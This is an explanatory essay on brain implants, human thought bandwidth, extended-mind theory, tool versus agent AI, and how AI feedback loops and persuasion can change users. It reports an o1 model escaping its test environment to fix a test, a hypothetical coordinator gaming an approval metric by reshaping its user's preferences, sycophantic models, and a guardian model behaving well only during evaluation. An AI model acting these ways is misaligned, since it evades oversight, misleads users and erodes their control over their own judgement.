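| Typing on a phone | 36 words a minute | 3.0 |
| Attempted speech at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
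| Expert typing on a keyboard | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Spoken presentation | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Bit rates from different tests are hard to compare. Neuralink says that a healthy person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits a second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different measure and reported about 5 bits a second for the mouse and less than half a bit for Brainfingers, a BCI headband. Any claim that an implant user has matched a mouse user therefore depends on both having taken the same test.

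### Neuralink and its rivals

Neuralink is the best known of the companies, and most of its figures come from its own announcements. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles them, reports 21 participants worldwide as of January 2026 and trials in four countries. No health authority has approved the device. The company says several participants have controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, one exceeded 10 in his first week, and others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. These speeds, if correct, are well above the 2.9 bits a second and 22 words a minute in the academic papers, but they describe the best performers in the company's own tests.

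Neuralink's speech implant trial, VOICE, is at an earlier stage. Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE*, a copy of the official register entry, lists six planned participants. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* gives October 2028 as the completion date and October 2029 as the deadline for reporting results. It listed no results as of its last check of the register in May 2026.

So far the public has seen a series of demonstrations. In a video from March 2026, a man with ALS named Kenneth Shock spoke through a computer in a copy of his own voice. Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !* reported a delay of a few seconds and imperfect decoding. РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink* gives Neuralink's target as 140 words a minute, compared with 18 for academic systems, but that comparison is out of date, since T15 already averages 56.

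The closest demonstration to the battery researcher's equipment came in November. According to Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), a VOICE participant phoned his wife through the implant and gave commands to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. A person and an AI agent were already working together through a brain implant, though the agent received the same kind of commands that other people type. Neuralink tested these features on one participant and published no figures for speed, accuracy or reliability.

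One of the new features detects from brain activity when the participant wants to speak, so he no longer has to press a button. This helps people with ALS, who gradually lose the ability to press one. But the button was also a reliable sign that the person meant to say something, which the software now has to infer. Kunz and colleagues' results suggest that software can do this, but nobody outside Neuralink can check how often its version is wrong.

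The other companies make different trade-offs between safety and detail. Paradromics (2026) announced in June that surgeons at the University of Michigan had placed the first implant in its trial to restore speech and computer control. Doctors insert Synchron's device through a blood vessel without opening the skull (РБК-Україна). This is safer but mostly limits the user to simple choices and clicks. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the surface of the brain.

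Merge Labs, Altman's start-up, is pursuing ultrasound, which would avoid putting electrodes in brain tissue. Ultrasound usually tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons by a second or more. That delay would seriously handicap a speech decoder that makes a new estimate every 80 milliseconds. The company would need to detect something faster than blood flow to compete with electrodes on speed, but a device that doesn't require brain surgery could appeal to far more healthy people.

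### Writing to the brain

An electrode can also send current into the brain, which excites whatever cells lie near its tip, including cells that do not normally act together. Recordings from the brain also mix signals from different cells, but engineers can tolerate this because a decoder learns from thousands of examples which patterns go with which sounds, and a language model corrects many of the remaining errors. To write to the brain, engineers have to know in advance which cells to excite and in what order, and then excite those and few others. They also depend on the person to report what the stimulation felt like.

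The most established uses avoid this problem because they do not have to convey a message. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, cites implants that treat epilepsy or Parkinson's disease by detecting an abnormal brain state and responding with stimulation. This can change a patient's life, but it requires no knowledge of how the brain represents a word or a fact.

Researchers have had some success with touch, which is a harder case. Jiang cites a 2021 experiment in which stimulating the brain gave a user sensations of touch from a robotic arm, and the user then controlled the arm better. Such feedback conveys contact or pressure, which is much simpler than an explanation of why an electrolyte failed.

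Visual implants convey far less detail than the eye does. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle compares implants that produce around a hundred tiny flashes of light with a spoken description of the scene, and concedes that the description is probably more useful to a blind person. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that all the patients with one older type of implant that stimulated cells in the retina were still legally blind. Several of the companies that made such implants had closed, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Neuralink is developing its own visual implant, called Blindsight.

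Angle runs Paradromics, so he has a commercial interest in implants, but his reply to Zheng and Meister is reasonable. He argues that people who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces again, and that a verbal description is no substitute. A blind patient may therefore have good reason to want a visual implant that would be useless to a healthy researcher who can look at a screen.

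Uploading skills would also be difficult because, as Jiang points out, a pianist's ability depends on her hands, muscles, hearing and years of correcting errors, as well as on patterns in her brain. Those patterns would not fit someone with shorter fingers and a different touch. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write facts or abstract ideas, which would matter more to a scientist than playing the piano.

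The review of implantable devices notes that speech implants do not yet give users feedback through stimulation. The battery researcher's screen and earpiece are therefore realistic.

### Ten bits a second

Musk's hopes for a faster link assume that the brain has much more to communicate than the body can express. In a remark quoted by Zheng and Meister, he says people "have a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow.

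Zheng and Meister think this is wrong. They estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. Their estimate is based on how many different actions a person could take in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. A typist who reaches 120 words a minute types two five-letter words a second, which is 10 bits a second at one bit a letter. How hard she strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

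To test whether fingers are the bottleneck, as a defender of Musk would argue, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One champion inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, and he took in 11.8 bits a second while he barely used his hands. A record holder at memorising packs of cards managed about 18 bits a second, and another who memorised ones and zeros managed about five.

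These results make it unlikely that the hands are the main bottleneck. Zheng and Meister also suggest why people feel that their inner life is much richer. At 10 bits a second, a person could take any of about a thousand actions or thoughts in the next second, and feels as if all of them were going on at once. They call this the "Musk illusion", and predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through an implant. Meister told Scientific American that a telephone would serve Musk just as well.

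The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The speech figure is three times the one they get for a spoken presentation by counting letters. Angle's range of 10 to 50 seems fairer. Even 50 bits a second does little to support Musk's argument, though, because an ordinary telephone line can carry far more.

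Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted by The New York Times (2024), objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright or help them recover when they trip. Including them would raise the rate enormously, he said, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection matters much less for telling an AI what to do than for controlling an artificial body, because instructions to an AI don't need to include the signals that control balance.

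A more serious gap is that these tasks all have right answers that an observer can check. Nobody has measured how fast a scientist forms a hunch about a failing battery, and nobody knows how to. Jiang accepts that people may have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings than their behaviour reveals, and says only experiments can settle how large it is.

Jiang doubts that this stream could be thousands of times faster, partly for evolutionary reasons. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold while their main rhythms stayed much the same, perhaps because brains had to coordinate with muscles that did not speed up. This evidence is suggestive at best, since brain rhythms don't measure how fast we think.

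Even if thought is slow, a cheap implant may not be enough, because recovering a few bits of intention may require recording a great deal of brain activity. Angle compares an implant to a police speed camera, which needs a detailed picture to read a number plate but only a few bytes to send the number to the billing office. T15's 256 electrodes produce far more data than the five bits of text per second decoded from them. More electrodes could make the text more accurate without making the person think any faster.

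### What a faster link would change

Implants already help people with paralysis a great deal. T15 can hold conversations that would otherwise be slow or impossible, and better recordings should bring him closer to normal speech. Jiang expects improvements to be largest early on, while the implant bypasses damaged nerves and corrects errors, and to shrink as the user's own pace becomes the limit.

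A healthy person starts much closer to that limit. Suppose the battery researcher asks, "Why does this electrolyte fail after two hundred charging cycles?" Those ten words would take her about 11 seconds at T15's pace and about four at a normal speaking pace, so she would do better to ask aloud unless she needed silence. An instant link would save her only a few seconds, while her simulation agent would work on the question for the length of a meeting.

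Her later decisions involve even less information. Choosing between two explanations takes one bit, and approving the purchase of chemicals takes another. Most of her effort goes into understanding the results. Reading a hundred-word summary of each of the six hundred simulations would take her four hours at 250 words a minute. A faster way to send orders would not shorten that time, and no present implant could put what the summaries say into her head.

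A wider link could still give her agents information that speech does not. According to Jiang, detailed recordings may reveal fatigue, shifts of attention, a sense of error or an action that someone is preparing but may yet abandon. An agent that detected her doubt about a result could flag that result for another look. But Jiang argues that a decoded state counts as communication only once the person has recognised and authorised it. An agent that acted on such signals without asking her would save time by making the decision itself.

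People can also get a lot done at the slow rate Zheng and Meister estimate, because a few words can set off a great deal of work when the listener already knows the background, as Jiang notes about ordinary conversation. The researcher's question is useful because her agents have her papers, measurements and old notes. Giving them better background knowledge might help her more than adding a thousand electrodes.

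People and AI would still differ in speed, because much of the difference arises inside the two kinds of mind. Zheng and Meister point out that people seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Nobody knows why, given how many neurons the brain has to spare. Machines do not have this limit. In tournaments of the video game *StarCraft*, the organisers had to slow robots down to a rate that people could match, even though both used the same controls.

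The implants described here have not raised a healthy person's reasoning above normal, and their makers did not design them to. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* reviewed 15 studies of electrodes placed inside the brain, covering 29 cases, and none of the participants had useful movement in their arms and legs. The trials measure words, clicks and errors, so they would be unlikely to detect an improvement in judgement. T15's implant restored his ability to express his thoughts, but he still does so more slowly than a healthy person talks.

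## How software outside the brain does part of a person's thinking

The chemicals the battery researcher ordered have arrived. She suspects that traces of water in the electrolyte form an acid that slowly corrodes the electrode. If she is right, drier cells should last longer. She now wants to know how much water a cell can tolerate.

### One task from start to finish

She begins by ordering the coordinator to "find the highest water content at which a cell survives three hundred cycles." This first decision sets both the question and the standard of success, since requiring five hundred cycles would give a different answer.

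The memory system then has to find a few useful passages among hundreds of thousands. A common method uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces from text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system makes a list from her order and scores every stored passage against it:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, the system multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. |a| is the length of list a when drawn as an arrow. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If her order is (4, 3), an old note about moisture at (3, 4) scores 24/25, or 0.96, while a travel receipt at (0, 5) scores 0.6. The system copies the twenty best passages into the text that the agents work from. A crucial note with odd wording might rank twenty-first, and the agents would work without it.

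The planning agent proposes 24 cells in three batches, which will occupy the laboratory's robots for a month. The researcher remembers a technician telling her in a corridor that the moisture sensor reads low. No transcript contains the remark, so only she can supply it. Her second decision is to approve the plan with a check of the sensor added.

The agent now works without her. After each batch it chooses the water content for the next, and it discards two cells whose readings look faulty. A month later it reports a limit of 20 parts per million. Her third decision is whether to believe that figure. She asks to see the discarded cells and finds that one had a loose contact, but the other looks sound and failed at 15 parts per million. She orders a repeat, which confirms the lower limit. Her fourth decision is how to respond to the lower limit. She can ask the supplier for a drier electrolyte,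 which will cost more, or look for an additive that neutralises the acid.

*Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that engineers should design AI as part of the user's self. As in Licklider's proposal, people set the goals and make the judgements, and AI does most of the work in between. Her four decisions fit this division of labour. The agent's choice to discard two cells fits less well, because it was a judgement about evidence and it changed the answer. The paper also argues that AI shapes what people attend to before they start to deliberate, where ordinary oversight cannot reach. In this task, that happened when the memory system chose twenty passages.

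They offer no experiment of their own, but they suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by comparing the person's conclusions with the AI's suggestions. If the researcher had accepted every report for a year, her third decision might be a formality, or the reports might simply have been right. To find out, somebody would have to slip in a few wrong ones.

The form of the report matters too. Erler and Müller describe two proposals for AI advisers on moral questions. One would work out what the user's stated values imply and recommend an action. The other would question the user, as Socrates did, until she had thought the matter through. The planning agent could report "20 parts per million", or it could ask, "Two cells failed below 20. Should they count?" Answering the question takes more of the researcher's time, but it leaves the judgement to her. Erler and Müller also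 warn that a company could design an adviser to steer users to its own products, and a researcher who sees only the final recommendation would have trouble noticing this.

She used the implant to send orders and approvals, which she could have typed instead. A colleague without an implant could use the same memory system, agents and robots, and would get the same answer, also after a month.

### Whether the software is part of her mind

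*The Extended Mind* (1998), a well-known paper by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, argues against treating the skull as the boundary of the mind. If they are right, a computer could be part of a person without being implanted. Their first example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape in their heads, but only about 100 to rotate it on the screen, plus 200 to choose the button. They often press the button just to see whether the shape will fit.

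Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button and the computer do the same work in the second case, and the only obvious difference is where it happens. Anyone who treats that difference as decisive has assumed the point in dispute. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if we would call a process thinking inside the head, we should also call it thinking outside the head.

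Gertler separates this claim about processing from a more contentious one about beliefs. To support the claim about beliefs, Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga goes to the same exhibition but remembers the address. People would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook guides his actions just as memory guides hers.

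One could object that Inga's brain retrieves her memories much faster than Otto can look things up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer with Lucy, whose brain retrieves memories slowly because of an old injury or unusual biology. She still believes what she remembers, as long as she can recall it easily. If they are right, the speed of an implant has little to do with whether an exocortex is part of a person's mind.

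They name four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last is necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing.

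The main objection comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who argue that a thing can interact closely with someone's thinking without being part of it. They call the mistake of assuming otherwise the "coupling-constitution fallacy". In their parody, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They add that ink on a page means something only because people have agreed on what it means, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark has replied that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that what matters is whether a part belongs to a larger system that does. This answers the parody but not the harder problem of telling a part of the system from a useful object nearby, for which the four features are only a rough guide.

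In *The Write Kind of Memory*, Popple objects that human memory rebuilds the past and monitors itself as it does so, which Otto's notebook can't do. An AI assistant is closer to memory in that it composes a new answer each time from whatever it has stored. But this also means it can make things up, as people do, which is a reason to trust it less than a notebook.

Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail their test on several counts, unless the user was unusually reliant, skilled and trusting. Many people now use AI assistants with that kind of reliance, skill and trust. An assistant is nearly always within reach, and an occasional lost connection no more disqualifies it than sleep disqualifies Inga's memory. But most of what an assistant says is new to the user, so the user cannot have accepted it before.

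The battery researcher's own measurements have all four features, provided that she relies on them. The papers she opened and never read do not have the last one. Her agents' explanations don't have it either, and she would be unwise to accept them automatically. Her archive is therefore a fair candidate for part of her mind, while the agents are more like colleagues. (Clark and Chalmers allow that a spouse, a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust.)

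Requiring automatic acceptance is worrying for safety. The planning agent would have come closer to being part of the researcher's mind if she had accepted its figure of 20 without looking at the discarded cells. Being part of someone's mind also doesn't guarantee obedience, since an accountant who holds some of his client's beliefs can still steal from her. The extended mind thesis therefore gives little support to the idea that a hybrid is safe because it is one agent. It does suggest that secretly editing the researcher's archive would be close to tampering with her brain. Clark and Chalmers say that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

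### Services, text and direct links

People could build an exocortex in very different ways. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. The collection is "comprehensive" because one of its services is developing new ones. It could therefore do anything a general AI could, without any single system needing broad goals of its own.

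Under this design, the researcher might have one service propose experiments, another look for flaws in them, and a third predict her objections. She would then choose among the results. Drexler also separates the systems that develop AI from the products they make, so that a product does not rewrite itself while she is using it. He admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and that services working together might behave like an agent that nobody designed.

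*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared just before large language models became prominent. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the earlier work neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. After reading Drexler, the post's author had pictured a separate model trained from scratch for each job. The researcher's four agents could easily be one model with four sets of instructions instead. A service that looks for flaws might well miss the same ones as the service it checks if both are built on the same model.

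"Cyborgism", which Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a pseudonymous co-author, Janus, proposed in 2023, gives the person much more to do. It uses a language model trained only to predict text, which can imitate a character with goals but has no lasting goals of its own. The person asks for several continuations of a text, keeps a promising one, and branches from there. She chooses the direction and keeps track of the work's purpose, using the model for its knowledge and the variety of its output. Dupuis and Janus hoped to speed up alignment research this way without building autonomous AI researchers.

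If the battery researcher asked for five continuations at each of four steps, she would read 20 passages and choose one of 625 possible paths. Her choices would contain only about nine bits of information, but they would determine the whole argument. She would have far more control than if she only approved a finished report, but the process would take far longer. The method also depends on the model remaining only a text predictor, and companies train most commercial models further to act as assistants or agents. Dupuis and Janus themselves worried that their methods might help people build more powerful AI.

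The AI researcher Beren Millidge has a more ambitious idea, which he calls speculative. He thinks brains and neural networks represent the world in broadly similar ways, so a fairly simple formula could translate between them. The formula might be mostly linear, meaning each number on one side is a weighted sum of the numbers on the other. A person could then exchange embeddings with a model instead of putting everything into words. Millidge imagines people downloading skills, adding new senses and sharing memories.

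He sees the limited bandwidth for reading from and writing to the brain as the main obstacle, and current implants are far from overcoming it. To fit the formula, engineers would also need many examples of a brain and a model representing the same thing, and nobody knows how to collect them for a hunch about a battery. Similar representations would not show that one system can safely alter the other.

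Even if the direct link works, the researcher's own decisions would be harder to identify than in the other two designs. With services or branching text, the model's contribution arrives as words that she can read and reject. A direct link, the only one of the three designs that needs an implant, might deliver it as something she simply seems to know. Clark and Chalmers quote a character in Maureen McHugh's novel *China Mountain Zhang* who has this experience with a computer system and wonders, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?"

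### From tools to agents

Both Drexler's services and cyborgism leave important choices to people, but people might not want to keep making them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that only give advice will lose out to AIs that act. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI as a safer default, as saying that a tool and an agent can share the same calculation. A programmer can therefore turn some tools into agents by changing only the last step, so that the program carries out its answer instead of displaying it.

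Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a person takes a share h of the total time, and the machine part becomes s times as fast, the gain is:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the agents and one for the researcher's decisions. If the agents become ten times as fast, the job takes 1.9 hours, and her hour is more than half of it. However fast the agents become, the job still takes at least the hour she needs, so it can never go more than ten times as fast as it did at first. The reason to remove the person therefore gets stronger as the machine part improves. Branwen's own example is a trading program in which a human overseer causes half the delay. Speeding up the rest of the program can at most double its overall speed, which would be a crippling disadvantage against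 a rival with no overseer.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can do whatever a tool does by giving its answer and then doing nothing, so it should never do worse if it has enough data to learn when to hold back. It can do better because it can choose what to learn from. To locate the water limit to within a thousandth of the possible range, the researcher would need about a thousand cells if the measurements were evenly spaced. A program that tests the midpoint, uses the result to rule out half the range, and repeats would need about ten, if every measurement were reliable. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it had to play against itself to go from professional to superhuman play.

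Much of this evidence concerns very limited agency. Branwen counts a network as acting when it chooses which part of an image to examine or how long to spend on a hard question. A program that halves the range ten times and stops also makes choices, but it has no aims beyond the measurement. His examples show that software often does better when it can choose its next step, but not that it needs broad goals or permission to spend money.

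*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which it calls "somewhat weaker". Suppose a researcher asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI itself may be the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. An honest tool might give this advice, and the researcher might follow it.

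Drexler accepts part of the economic argument. He expects AI to take direct control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance and financial trading. But he thinks senior people will keep strategic decisions, which are less urgent, have higher stakes and often lack a clear standard of success. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options, and a person in a hurry can choose from a short list. People can also approve fast responses in advance. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but that strategy allows a very rapid counterstrike.

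Drexler's reply works well when strategic decisions are rare. A company that chooses its direction once a year loses little by thinking about it for a week, but one that has to reconsider every hour might lose a lot. The reply also requires the person to understand the options well enough to choose between them, because if she always takes the first one on the list, the AI is making the decision.

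Since then, agents have become ordinary products. In 2025 and 2026 AI companies sold systems that write and test software, search the web and operate a computer, and Neuralink's trial participant gave orders to one through his implant. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that agents make business sense and that users want them. It is a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence. It also mentions that an OpenAI model, o1, broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. The page is meant to persuade, but its commercial explanation is hard to dispute.

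Branwen was therefore right that people would buy agents once they could. The evidence for his claim about intelligence is less clear, because companies build these agents by first training a language model to predict text and then training it on tasks by trial and error. Both kinds of training help, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Part of Drexler's position still holds. He always allowed for agents that do a set task and stop, and many of the new products work this way, with a person naming the task and the agent choosing the steps. The spread of these products weakens his case that general-purpose agents would have little practical appeal, since a single model can now translate, plan and write code, and turning it into an agent takes little extra work. But it does not show that people will hand over strategic decisions.

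Turchin and colleagues imagined a person surrounded by tool AIs. Someone building that hybrid today could buy AI agents, but would have to give up some of the agents' speed and convenience to use them only as tools.

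## How the machine part can change the person

The argument that a hybrid has no alignment problem holds only if the battery researcher keeps her values through years of work with her implant and agents. Most of the evidence on whether she would comes from people using ordinary screens, and a little comes from people with implants.

### Closed loops

In a closed loop, two systems keep adjusting to each other. T15's decoder recalibrates as his brain signals drift. The man who learned to type three times as fast did so with a decoder whose design stayed the same. The researcher's implant cannot write to her brain, but her eyes and ears complete the loop. The coordinator shows her something, she reacts, and it uses her reaction to choose what to show her next.

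This helps her as long as the coordinator succeeds only by understanding her. But understanding is hard to measure, so an engineer might instead reward the coordinator for the number of proposals she approves in an hour. Suppose she takes ten minutes to read a thorough proposal and approves 60 per cent of them, or 3.6 an hour. She takes two minutes to read a simple one and approves 80 per cent, or 24 an hour. The coordinator will learn to send simple proposals. After a year she may have lost patience with thorough ones and approve even fewer, which gives the coordinator more reason to send simple ones. Its score can rise because it fits its proposals to what she wants or because it changes what she wants, and the engineer can't tell which from the score alone.

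Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, fear that this could happen inside a BCI that uses a brain foundation model. These models are neural networks that learn general patterns from huge collections of brain recordings and then adapt to particular tasks. A device built on one might detect the brain preparing for an action before the person is aware of intending it, and respond within milliseconds. The user may have no way to see that the software has misread her, as she would if she typed a wrong letter. She might even find reasons for a choice that the device had nudged her into. Because brains rewire themselves with practice, long use could also make her more dependent on the device or easier to influence.

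All this describes what could happen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that subtle changes to a BCI's feedback can bias decisions without the user noticing, but they cite an article on international law and a policy paper on national security, not an experiment. They also acknowledge that present technology cannot read arbitrary thoughts. Consumers can already buy closed-loop devices, including headbands that monitor brain activity during sleep and play sounds to influence it.

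Better evidence for such a loop comes from an experiment with an on-screen AI, described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. People judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed. Repeated use of the AI also made people's own judgements more biased in the same way, although classifying faces is a long way from deciding what matters in life.

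A company that trained its model to maximise return visits could end up training it to flatter. The Transmitter describes a study of 11 AI models that affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more, were more likely to come back, and often called the flattering models "objective". A flattering coordinator might not give the researcher any new values, but she would hear fewer objections to the biases she already had.

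### A duty of loyalty

The law imposes fiduciary duties on doctors, lawyers and trustees because they have power over people who cannot easily check their work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to extend these duties to BCIs. A duty of loyalty would put the user's welfare before profit or anyone else's interests, and duties of care and confidentiality would cover testing and the handling of brain data. The duties would legally bind the company, and engineers would also build them into the device. One model would decode brain signals and propose actions. A separate "guardian model" would check each proposal against written rules and block any that broke them.

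The main example is a paralysed person with a robotic arm. When the device detects that the brain is preparing to reach, it may make the arm more responsive, but it must not move the arm until the person consciously intends to reach. The device also compares what it decoded with what the person then deliberately did. If they differ, it recalibrates and gives more weight to the conscious signals.

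The rule against moving first is valuable because engineers can test it by recording a thousand reaches and counting how often the arm moved too early. This test would detect a decoder that had drifted away from the user's intentions, but not one that had changed them. If the battery researcher has come to prefer simple proposals, her deliberate choices will match the coordinator's predictions, and the test will show no errors. To detect the change, a guardian would need a record of what she used to want and a way to tell manipulation from an ordinary change of mind. Nobody has a reliable way to make that distinction.

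Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Experts could train the guardian by rewarding decisions that respect the user, but it might learn to behave well during evaluation and pursue something else afterwards. A company in financial trouble could weaken it. As electrodes wear out, software might fill in missing signals with guesses that no longer reflect what the user intends.

An overprotective guardian might refuse to share a user's brain data with a research project that she has carefully considered and wants to join. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that it should warn her, ask questions if she seems confused, and then let her decide. This respects her freedom but gives little protection to someone whose judgement the device has already altered.

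They therefore want outside checks as well, such as review boards, audits, and independent trusts that hold people's brain data. These would work best against deliberate disloyalty. If the researcher's employer paid to have the coordinator favour its own chemicals, a court could examine the contract. The checks would be less useful against a gradual shift that nobody intended, because there would be no such contract.

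A loyal device would also be dangerous to other people if its user were cruel. Lawyers owe loyalty to their clients but may not help them commit crimes. A hybrid powerful enough to matter for AI safety would need similar limits, and somebody other than its core person would have to set them.

### Electrodes that stimulate the brain

Deep brain stimulation offers the most direct evidence about implants that write to the brain. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a device sends electrical pulses through them to ease the tremor, slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Psychiatrists also use the treatment experimentally for conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

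Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, points out that some patients with Parkinson's disease have developed hypersexuality after deep brain stimulation and others have reported greater apathy. The doctors were trying to treat the patients' movement, but these are changes in what people want and how much they care. The argument for hybrids depends on both staying fixed.

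An implant can also change how a person sees herself without treating anything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. After the company that made it collapsed, surgeons removed the device. In her words, this was "taking away a part of me", and she afterwards brought a lawsuit over the harm to her identity and her autonomy. A person who feels this way about a device has a strong reason to accept whatever terms its maker sets for keeping it.

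Researchers dispute how often deep brain stimulation changes personality. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues questioned whether ethicists had enough data to support their claims. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues replied that even the trials Gilbert's group wanted might not show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. In their 2021 review, *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues noted a lack of randomised trials.

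Without a comparison group, researchers can't easily separate the effect of the current from the effects of the disease, its drugs or the experience of getting better. Averages can also mislead, because the average score may hardly move if one patient becomes reckless and another apathetic.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a change in personality. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* notes that no definition of personality is generally accepted. One definition discussed in *Becoming more oneself?*, a paper about OCD patients, is so broad that it includes sensation and movement, which means any treatment that stops a tremor would count as changing the patient's personality.

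In OCD, some change in the person may be the purpose of the treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* describes patients who think more clearly and act more in line with their own desires once stimulation suppresses their obsessive thoughts. The paper also calls much of the ethical debate speculative. A woman who no longer spends her mornings washing her hands may say she has become more herself, and she is probably right. But an enhanced person whose values had changed for the worse might say the same.

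Adaptive stimulation, which reads brain activity and adjusts the current in response, is the closest medical technology to a two-way hybrid. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30 per cent of the researchers raised possible unwanted effects on personality and identity. They mentioned mania in OCD patients and the difficulty of dealing with patients who do not recognise that their mental state is harming them. The percentage does not measure how many patients came to harm.

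Stimulation can evidently alter some people's motives, but none of these cases involved steering a patient towards a goal somebody else had chosen. An electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip, so it would be poorly suited to instilling a political opinion. The findings also have little bearing on implants like T15's, which only record brain activity.

### Arguments and suggestions on a screen

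Words can steer people far more precisely than electric current can, and AI now uses them very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had a neutral chat.

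The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to research them. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment about donations to Save the Children, people who talked with AI gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked with professional fundraisers.

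AI was more persuasive than human debaters mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had extra coaching disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

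If AI persuades by delivering a lot of information quickly, an implant that delivered it faster than reading might make its user easier to persuade. That would weaken the case for relying on a faster link to AI to keep people in control. Nobody has tested whether an implant would have this effect, because no such implant exists. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may already leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

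Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. One conversation with a stranger therefore has only a small lasting effect. But the battery researcher talks to her agents every day, and a coordinator could raise the same point every week rather than rely on one conversation. The participants also changed their minds about policies, which people can do without changing their basic values.

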